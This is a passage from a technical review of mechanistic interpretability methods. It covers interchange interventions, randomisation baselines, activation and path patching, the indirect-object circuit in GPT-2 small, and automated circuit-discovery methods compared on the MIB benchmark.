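Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of such trials in which they agree. If the base and source are always the same input, nothing changes inside the network, and IIA is just the rate at which the two models' outputs match.

The lending networks show what the test adds. One hypothesis is that a single hidden unit records whether both conditions for approval hold. Another is that a unit records a cancellation, for steady income with high debt, and the network approves anyone with a steady income unless the cancellation is on. There are four possible bases and four possible sources, so each hypothesis faces 16 trials. Counting any output above 0.5 as an approval, the results are:

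| Hypothesis | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| One unit records that both conditions hold | 16 of 16 | 12 of 16 at best |
| One unit records a cancellation | 10 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

SHAP and a LIME-style fit did not distinguish these networks on the same four inputs. However, the first hypothesis also scores 16 of 16 on network B if it is about u and v together instead of a single unit. This version is consistent with the cancellation account but coarser, because it treats the hidden layer as one step. A perfect score therefore does not settle how much detail an explanation should have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this depends partly on what the explanation is for.

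Geiger and colleagues work through a larger case, in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the right answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. They set the weights of a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm, and confirm by computer that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network. The interventions include 81³ = 531,441 combinations of one base input and two source inputs.

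The weights of a network trained on the task instead look uninformative. Distributed alignment search can still find the algorithm by learning a rotation of the hidden layer, so that it can use directions in activation space instead of individual units. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) credits later work on this method with making interchange interventions practical for large language models.

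*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which interventions to test. The theory also does not limit how complicated the translation between network and algorithm may be, so the researcher must decide both.

### The dead salmon objection

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond, because the standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods have a similar weakness, since many return plausible explanations for networks with random weights. It also argues that there is a deeper problem that better statistics alone will not fix.

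On this view every explanation is a simplified stand-in for the network, including a mechanistic one. Researchers infer it from a finite number of runs in order to answer certain causal questions. Three choices define the task: a distribution μ over questions, a set of allowed explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

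Probes, SHAP, circuits and causal abstraction all fit this description. IIA equals 1 − L(e) if the questions are equally likely interchange interventions and each wrong output counts as one error. A task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences everyone agrees to ignore.

In the first of the paper's experiments on probes, the researchers trained linear probes on each layer of the language model BERT to tell positive from negative film reviews, and did the same for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the probes on the random copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the probes on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

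A third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token vectors that enter the first layer already gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through layers with random weights reduced the R² to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training added some information about location, though much less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

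These are good reasons to distrust a probe that has only beaten random guessing. They are not direct evidence against interventions, because a probe reads activations without changing them. The case against causal methods rests on a short proof and two earlier studies.

The proof uses a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units, P and Q, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Suppose we test a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and comparing its output with the full network's. The circuits {P}, {Q} and {P, Q} all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because P and Q are interchangeable. Further interventions can distinguish the three circuits. If we set P to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but {Q} alone would output 0. A similar intervention on Q rules out {P}, leaving only {P, Q}.

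More interventions do not always help this much. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, then searched it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its outputs perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings as a set of logic gates. They also tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions. Both achieved a perfect IIA, in a combined total of 159 different placements in the network. In other small networks, the number of valid explanations grew with network size but fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once. Nobody can repeat such a search on a large model, so it is unknown whether the problem is as bad there.

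Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm perfectly if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complex. In practice, they reached 100% IIA even when language models with random weights had to choose the right name to complete a sentence. A complex enough translation can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Allowing only linear translations avoids this result, but the test can then miss anything the network encodes non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues had wanted to avoid such a restriction. Sutter and colleagues also found that the translation needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on, which suggests that a high IIA means more when a simple translation achieves it.

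### The proposed remedy

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends first running the same method on randomised versions of the network. If T measures how well an explanation fits and there are n randomised versions, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised versions with T at least as high as the real network's) / (n + 1).

Twenty versions are enough to reach p ≈ 0.048, and some kinds of randomisation require no more computation than one run of the model. The paper calls this test a low bar. It filters out explanations that the method would also have produced for a random network, but it cannot distinguish between two explanations that both pass.

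The paper therefore also asks researchers to state their questions, which explanations they allow and how they measure error. They should then report how much error the best explanation leaves and how uncertain the result is. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. Researchers could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but readers would be able to see that choice. For large networks, the hardest part is finding interventions that distinguish the competing explanations. In the example with P and Q, the right interventions were obvious because the network was simple.

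### What is left of the contrast with surrogates?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast mechanistic work, which extracts explanations already in the network, with after-the-fact methods, which may produce "just-so stories" that happen to fit. If the dead salmon argument is right, looking inside a network does not guarantee this difference, because a circuit can also be a just-so story. The argument is compatible with the possibility that a network may implement one particular algorithm, but anyone who claims to have found it needs evidence that rules out other algorithms.

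The remaining difference is in the questions researchers can ask. Geiger and colleagues show that LIME's measure of fidelity treats the network as a causal model with two variables, input and output. Researchers who intervene on activations can also ask questions that such a model cannot express. When at least one candidate explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can reduce the number of candidates that do, but cannot increase it.

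If a surrogate model is meant only to predict approvals, outputs alone can show that it is correct. A mechanistic explanation also specifies an algorithm and where in the network it runs, so it takes more evidence to rule out the many more possible alternative explanations.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that prediction or control may not require a unique explanation. An auditor checking whether a lending model infers income from postcode may not need one either. The auditor has an answer if every explanation that survives testing includes that step. If only some include it, the auditor needs an intervention for which those explanations predict different results.

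## How do interventions trace a behaviour to parts of a network?

An interchange intervention tests an algorithm that someone has already proposed. Researchers starting on a new behaviour usually don't have one yet, so they first use activation patching to find which parts of the network matter. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching one part at a time at this stage, and many parts at once to confirm a finished hypothesis.

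### Activation patching step by step

The experiment needs two similar inputs that lead to different outputs. A language model should complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The first is the clean input and the second the corrupted input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

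1. Run the clean input and record the activations.
2. Run the corrupted input and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted input again, but replace one activation with its clean value and let the network recompute everything that depends on it.

The researcher repeats the third run for each layer, position or attention head of interest. The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Writing LD for this difference, the recovery score is

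recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities because each component adds to the residual stream, and so adds a fairly stable amount to the logit difference. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference is also unaffected by anything that raises both answers' logits equally. However, a patch that merely damages the model can look helpful, because the corrupted run starts with a high logit for the wrong answer, which the damage can lower. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

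### Patching the loan network

Network B from the lending example computes u − v, where u = ReLU(x1) and v = ReLU(x1 − x2). For an applicant with a steady income and low debt, (1, 1), u is 1, v is 0 and the output is 1. With this as the clean input, two different corrupted inputs give opposite results:

| Corrupted input | u, v | Output | Recovery from patching u | Recovery from patching v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
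| (1, 0) | 1, 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The unit v looks entirely responsible for the approval when the comparison is an applicant with high debt, and u does when it is an applicant with no steady income. Each result is correct for its own comparison, just as Shapley values are correct for their baseline. A unit with the same value in both runs always scores zero, however much the network depends on it.

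In language models, the choice of prompts also determines which parts patching finds. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian translation finds where the model represents the language of the prompt, while patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark. Neither comparison would reveal parts that respond equally to both of its prompts.

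Some researchers corrupt the input by adding random noise to the token vectors instead of changing words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the peak effect in a group of early-to-middle MLP layers was two to five times as high as with word replacement. They suspect that noise puts the network into states it never reaches on real text, and they recommend replacing words.

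### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Patching a part's clean values into a corrupted run, often called denoising, tests whether that part is enough to restore the behaviour. The reverse, noising, puts the part's corrupted values into a clean run to test whether the behaviour needs that part, and the results can disagree completely with those from denoising.

Take again the network that copies its input to units P and Q and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Let the clean input be 1 and the corrupted input 0. Denoising either unit alone restores the output, so denoising identifies both units. Noising either unit alone changes nothing because the other is still 1, so noising identifies neither. If the network instead required both units to be 1, noising would identify both and denoising would identify neither.

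A patch that doesn't change the output is therefore weak evidence that the patched part is irrelevant. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". This conclusion doesn't follow if the network needs two parts at once and the experimenter restored only one.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that noising can recover every part of an AND relationship but not of an OR relationship, while denoising can recover every part of an OR but not of an AND. Both recover parts whose effects add up. Most methods that search for circuits automatically rely on noising, so Chen and colleagues combine it with denoising. In the language models they studied, OR relationships typically linked backup routes for the same function, while AND relationships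 often linked different functions that the task required.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Ablation removes a part's contribution to a normal run. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero, mean ablation with its average over a reference set, and resampling ablation with its value from another input. Resampling ablation is thus activation patching in the noising direction. On the input (1, 1), where network B normally outputs 1, they give:

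| Replacement | Output with u replaced | Output with v replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 |
| Average over the four binary inputs (u = 0.5, v = 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Values from (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Values from (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Zeroing an activation can break more than the researcher intended, because later parts of the network may rely on its usual level. Mean ablation avoids this by keeping whatever is constant across the reference set and removing what varies. But the average may itself be a value that never occurs, like v = 0.25 here.

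Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that the choice of ablation method can change which parts belong to a circuit. In one example, a tiny transformer compiled from a known program reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys it and makes the connection look essential. Which result is right depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task, and someone has to decide that even when the program is known.

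### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything later in the network. It cannot show whether a head acts on the output directly or through another head. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate these effects. It changes only what a chosen receiver gets from a chosen sender:

1. Record all activations on the original input and on a new input.
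2. Rerun the original input with the sender set to its value from the new input and all other heads held at their original values.
3. Record what the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the original input once more, give the receiver the recorded value, and recompute everything after it.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths by rewriting the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. For network B this gives

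B(a, b, c) = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b − c),

where a and b are both copies of income and c is low debt. For an applicant with a steady income and high debt, a = b = 1, c = 0 and the output is 0. Setting only a to 0 gives −1, setting only b to 0 gives 1, and setting both to 0 gives 0. Changing this applicant's income therefore has no overall effect, but only because an effect through u and an equal and opposite effect through v cancel out. No experiment that changes the income input as a whole could separate them.

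A hypothesis in this framework is a list of paths that matter. The test feeds a different input to all the other paths and measures how much the output changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this test on induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Nathan" appeared earlier and the current token is "N", these heads help the model predict "athan". In the simplest account, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head finds the token marked with the current one and copies it as the prediction. In a two-layer transformer, this account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's prediction error. Allowing more first-layer heads to pass on information about the relevant tokens raised that to 48.6%.

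### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching in what they believed was then the largest attempt to trace a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such prompts, built from 15 templates, the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

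A simple algorithm solves the task by finding the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the 144 heads carry out roughly these steps.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
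| Induction heads | 4 | Produce a similar signal from the previous token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the last position and turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Contribute mainly when the name movers are missing |

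The researchers worked backwards from the output. Their comparison prompts used the same sentences but with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Patching three of the heads greatly reduced the logit difference, and patching two others greatly increased it. The first three heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the model's internal vector for a name through each head's weights and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

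Simple activation patching would have missed much of this. When Zhang and Nanda later patched whole heads one at a time and measured the logit difference, they detected only one of the three name movers.

Path patching into the name movers' queries then revealed the four S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads transmit two things, the position of the first "John" and the identity of the repeated name. They tested this by patching in activations from prompts where one or both signals pointed to the wrong name. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 with the wrong identity, to −0.99 with the wrong position, and to −3.16 with both. A simple sum fits the results well:

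logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · identity,

where each signal is 1 if correct and −1 if reversed, and identity is 0 if the name is random. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. This is much stronger evidence than a drop after ablation, because the experiment tests what the heads transmit as well as whether they matter.

The evidence for the earliest groups of heads is weaker. Altering the position signal in the duplicate token and induction heads caused at least 88% of the drop that altering the S-inhibition heads did, which supports including these earlier heads in the circuit. But on random text, only two of the three duplicate token heads and two of the four induction heads clearly behaved as their names suggest. Wang and colleagues also skipped some checks of the weights for lack of time.

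### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit C as a whole, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it, using averages from the three-name prompts. They also ablated the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit does not use them, but left the MLPs in place. F(C) is the average logit difference after these ablations, and F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model.

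For a circuit C to be faithful, its performance F(C) must be close to the full model's performance F(M). F(M) was 3.56 and the difference |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the full model's performance.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar under damage. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where ∖K means "with K ablated". In the network with P and Q, the circuit {P} is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Ablating P leaves it with nothing, while the full network still works through Q. There were far too many subsets of the 26 heads to test, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups, and subsets that a search had chosen to make the gap large. The first two gave small gaps. The search found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the full model's entire score, so the circuit fails this criterion. The subsets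 it found mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

Minimality requires every head to be useful in some setting. For each head v in C there should be a subset K, not containing v, for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. With all four S-inhibition heads ablated, for instance, the circuit scored 0.24, and restoring one of them raised this to 1.01. All the heads passed, but the weakest changed the score by only about 1% of the full model's.

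A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness score of 0.1, which Wang and colleagues call comparable to the larger circuit's. The score alone would not have justified including the missing heads, but ablating random subsets easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

The proposed algorithm also implies that repeating both names should make the model err more often. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, GPT-2 small gave "John" the higher logit 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. Repeating both names therefore increased errors as predicted, although the model still usually gave "Mary" the higher logit.

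### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had made up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation between whole attention layers when language models recall facts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports it for many individual heads in later layers, on ordinary text, though the repair was incomplete.

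The negative name movers are part of the explanation. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them on ordinary text and found that it has a general role. When earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared, this head lowers that word's logit. When they ablated everything the head does except this mechanism, 76.9% of its effect remained. If the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the negative heads suppress it less, so the logit difference partly recovers. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the name task.

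Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating parts do not switch on in response to damage at all. Instead of deleting a signal, they varied its strength λ from 1, its normal value, through 0 to −1, its value on the opposite input. If r is a later part of the network, its contribution to the answer followed

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ.

If a part switched on only after damage, its response would stay flat and then jump. A straight line with negative γ_r means that the part also opposes the signal in the intact model, and ablation only removes what it was opposing. In the name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a straight line with a negative slope. The other three may involve a second mechanism.

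### Other measurements, prompts and models

The 87% figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, which matches the hypothesis more closely, the median score rose well above 100%. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and so did ablating heads at every token position. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit often fails to match the model on a single sentence even though it matches on average.

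Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested it on prompts that mention "Mary" two or three times. They define faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so that 1 is ideal:

| Mentions of "Mary" | Model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
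| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the full model on the longer prompts, although it should have failed because both names repeat and discarding repeated names leaves no answer. Nainani and colleagues attributed this to how the circuit was tested. Running the circuit alone cuts every route into the duplicate-detecting heads except the one from the second "John". These heads can then flag only "John" as repeated, so the circuit discards it and correctly answers "Mary". In the full model, the heads also receive input from the repeated "Mary".

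When the researchers searched for new circuits on these prompts, they found all the same heads, with 92% and 85% overlap in connections. This is good evidence that the heads matter beyond the original templates. The three-step algorithm is less well supported, because it cannot explain how the full model usually answers the longer prompts correctly.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extends the task to six models, including LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. It removes small sets of directions from the activations at the second "John", at the last position, or at both, and measures performance by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. In GPT-2 small, removing the directions at the second "John" lowered the AUC to 0.52. In the other five models, the same removal left the AUC between 0.76 and 0.88, and only removing directions at both positions brought it to 0.55 or below. Ablating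 one position at a time in those models would therefore have underestimated the importance of both.

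## How are circuits found automatically?

Wang and colleagues found the name circuit in GPT-2 small through a long series of path patching experiments, using the results of each to choose the next. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides such work into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a way to measure it. They then decide what counts as a part, such as a whole attention head or a single neuron. Finally, they patch parts repeatedly until they have removed everything the behaviour doesn't need. Automatic methods take over this last step.

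### The search problem

These methods treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs. All nodes read from and add to the residual stream, so each has an edge to every later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when a head's query, key and value count as separate inputs.

To remove the edge from node u to node v, the researcher gives v the output that u has on a corrupted prompt, while other nodes still get u's normal output. For a proposed circuit, the input to v is

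Σ_u [ i_uv · z_u + (1 − i_uv) · z′_u ],

where z_u is u's output in the current run, z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and i_uv is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for all others.

Testing one edge takes one run of the model per prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which is few enough to test one at a time, but they form 2^32,491 possible circuits, which is too many to test. The problem is worse in larger models because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

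All the search methods start from pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and a measure of the output. Some return a set of edges, while others score every edge so that the researcher can build a circuit of the desired size.

### ACDC: removing one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output:

1. Take a node and corrupt one of its incoming edges.
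2. Measure how far the output of the reduced graph now is from the full model's, using the KL divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when the two probability distributions are identical.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to earlier nodes.

One test of ACDC used the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five types of component in their circuit.

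Because ACDC never reconsiders a removed edge, its result can depend on the order in which it tests edges. In the earlier network where either P or Q is enough to produce the output, ACDC removes whichever unit's edge it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected the result in one of their experiments.

ACDC's results also depend on the values used to replace activations. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it did poorly with activations from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. In the name task, it found the negative name mover heads only at very small thresholds, because removing a head that works against the right answer does little harm to the output.

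### Attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

Attribution patching replaces the separate experiments with an estimate from gradients. If e is the activation that passes along an edge and L is the metric, then

effect of corrupting e ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients for all edges, however many there are. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used these estimates to rank edges and kept the k with the largest absolute scores. This is edge attribution patching, or EAP.

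EAP's formula comes from input attribution. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes it as essentially the same as an older method that scores each input token by its gradient times its difference from a baseline. EAP applies this calculation to internal edges and uses the corrupted prompt as the baseline. One advantage of scoring edges is that each score estimates the effect of patching that edge, so a researcher can check the score by patching the edge and measuring the effect.

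When Syed and colleagues made this check on a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates were about twice as large as the real patching effects and explained only 27% of their variation. Yet across three tasks, EAP matched circuits found by hand better overall than ACDC did. A rough estimate can still rank the most important edges near the top. Both groups of researchers acknowledge that the hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain.

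EAP cannot use the KL divergence as its metric, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing is patched, so its gradient is zero for every edge. *AtP* (2024) describes two other ways attribution patching misses important parts of the network. First, when a head already gives almost all its attention to one position, the function that produces the attention weights is nearly flat, so the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a large change. It proposes recomputing those weights exactly. Second, positive and negative effects can nearly cancel. Randomly dropping parts of the gradient during the backward pass helps to expose these effects.

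Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the layers that come after the patched part. Let δ be the change in the activation, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. The true effect is

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + a remainder,

and attribution patching keeps only the first term. Suppose the metric is a². Changing a from 1 to 0 lowers it by 1, but the slope at a = 1 predicts a fall of 2. The second term adds back 1, which gives the exact answer.

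Earlier corrections relied on the curvature of the patched part itself. Across three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Their correction takes about three times as long as a single backward pass, and they suggest applying it only where the second term is large compared with the first. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that splits the change into five smaller steps cut the error by up to 82%.

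### Integrated gradients for edges

Hanna and colleagues borrowed a second idea from input attribution. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m blends of the clean and corrupted prompts:

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂v, evaluated at the input x′ + (k/m)(x − x′),

where k runs from 1 to m, x and x′ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∂L/∂v is the gradient with respect to v's input. They use m = 5, so the method costs about five times as much as EAP. It also works with the KL divergence, whose gradient is no longer zero on the blended prompts.

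The network with P and Q shows how the averaging changes the scores. Its output is 1 − ReLU(1 − P − Q), with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. The output is flat at the clean input, so EAP gives both edges a score of zero. Zero is the exact effect of patching either edge alone, but a circuit built from these scores would omit both edges. The slope changes from 1 to 0 halfway between the inputs, so exact integration gives each edge a score of size 0.5. These scores are wrong as estimates of patching one edge, but they identify both parts that carry the signal.

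Something similar seems to happen in real models. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG was not consistently more accurate than EAP at estimating patching effects, but its circuits were at least as faithful and often much more so. In a task about matching verbs to subjects, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP too low, and little else works without that edge. On the name task, however, EAP and EAP-IG circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when scored with the logit difference, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

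### Learning which edges to keep

EAP and EAP-IG score edges separately, although the effect of removing one edge depends on which others remain. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) instead choose all the edges together. They freeze the model's weights and let each i_uv in the formula for a circuit take any value from 0 to 1. Gradient descent then adjusts these values, called masks, to keep the KL divergence low while a penalty pushes most of them towards zero. At the end, they keep only the edges whose masks are above a cut-off such as 0.5.

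Each training step needs a forward and a backward pass, so the cost depends mainly on the number of steps. Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three approaches on the name task in GPT-2 small, using one H100 processor and circuits that left out 96.6% of the edges:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
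| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning produced a useful circuit at this size. On simpler tasks, such as the name task with a single sentence template, the three methods' results were much closer. Edge Pruning also exactly recovered the known circuits of two compiled transformers.

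Its main practical drawback is that it uses a lot of memory. Each node may now receive a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the computer has to store those outputs separately instead of as one running total. The penalty also favours leaving out duplicates such as P or Q.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Until 2025, researchers mostly compared new methods on tasks and measures of their own choosing. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its tasks are the name task, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset, which has an easy and a hard part. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The researchers also trained a circuit into a fifth, tiny model, so they know which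 circuit a method should find there.

For each method, the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measures the faithfulness f of each. Here f is 0 for a fully ablated model and 1 for the intact one. With k for the proportion of edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the model's, including the model's weaknesses, and 0 is best. The table gives CMD for some of the methods. The last column shows how well each method separated the edges of the known circuit from the other edges, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

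| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Names, Llama | Hard science, Llama | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
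| Attribution patching of neurons | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Learned masks (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.74 |

Averaged over all tasks, EAP-IG with blended prompts did best on both measures, though no method was best in every case. Real patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen and on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow, and that the effects of removing single edges may not predict the effect of removing many at once. The table has gaps because real patching would have taken over a week on the larger models, and the learned masks, which come from a method called uniform gradient sampling, did not fit in the memory of one 80-gigabyte processor.

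Small differences in CMD can matter more than they seem to. The integral weights every percentage point of circuit size equally, so a method whose circuits recover nothing below 2% of the edges and everything above that would still score about 0.02. The circuits people might hope to read usually have fewer than 2% of the edges.

A second track of the benchmark tests methods for locating a given variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition problem. Distributed alignment search did best on this track. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features, and these features did no better than the model's individual units.

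*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports newer results from an open competition in which three teams entered circuit-finding methods. One team averaged the scores of three EAP variants and Edge Pruning, which raised CPR for the name task in GPT-2 small from 1.85 for EAP-IG alone to 2.43. (CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit without the parts that oppose the right answer may outperform the model.) Another team recalculated EAP-IG scores on resampled prompts and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. This raised CPR for the name task in Llama from 2.08 to 2.39, but the same model's CMD on multiple-choice questions worsened from 0.14 to 0.45. A method that scores whole paths matched the best CMD on GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but got 0.57 on Qwen. The gains do not yet carry over reliably from one model or task to another.

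### Circuits for a single prompt

A task circuit describes what a model does on average over many similar prompts, which is not enough to explain why the model gave a particular answer. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) instead search for the edges that produce the answer to one prompt.

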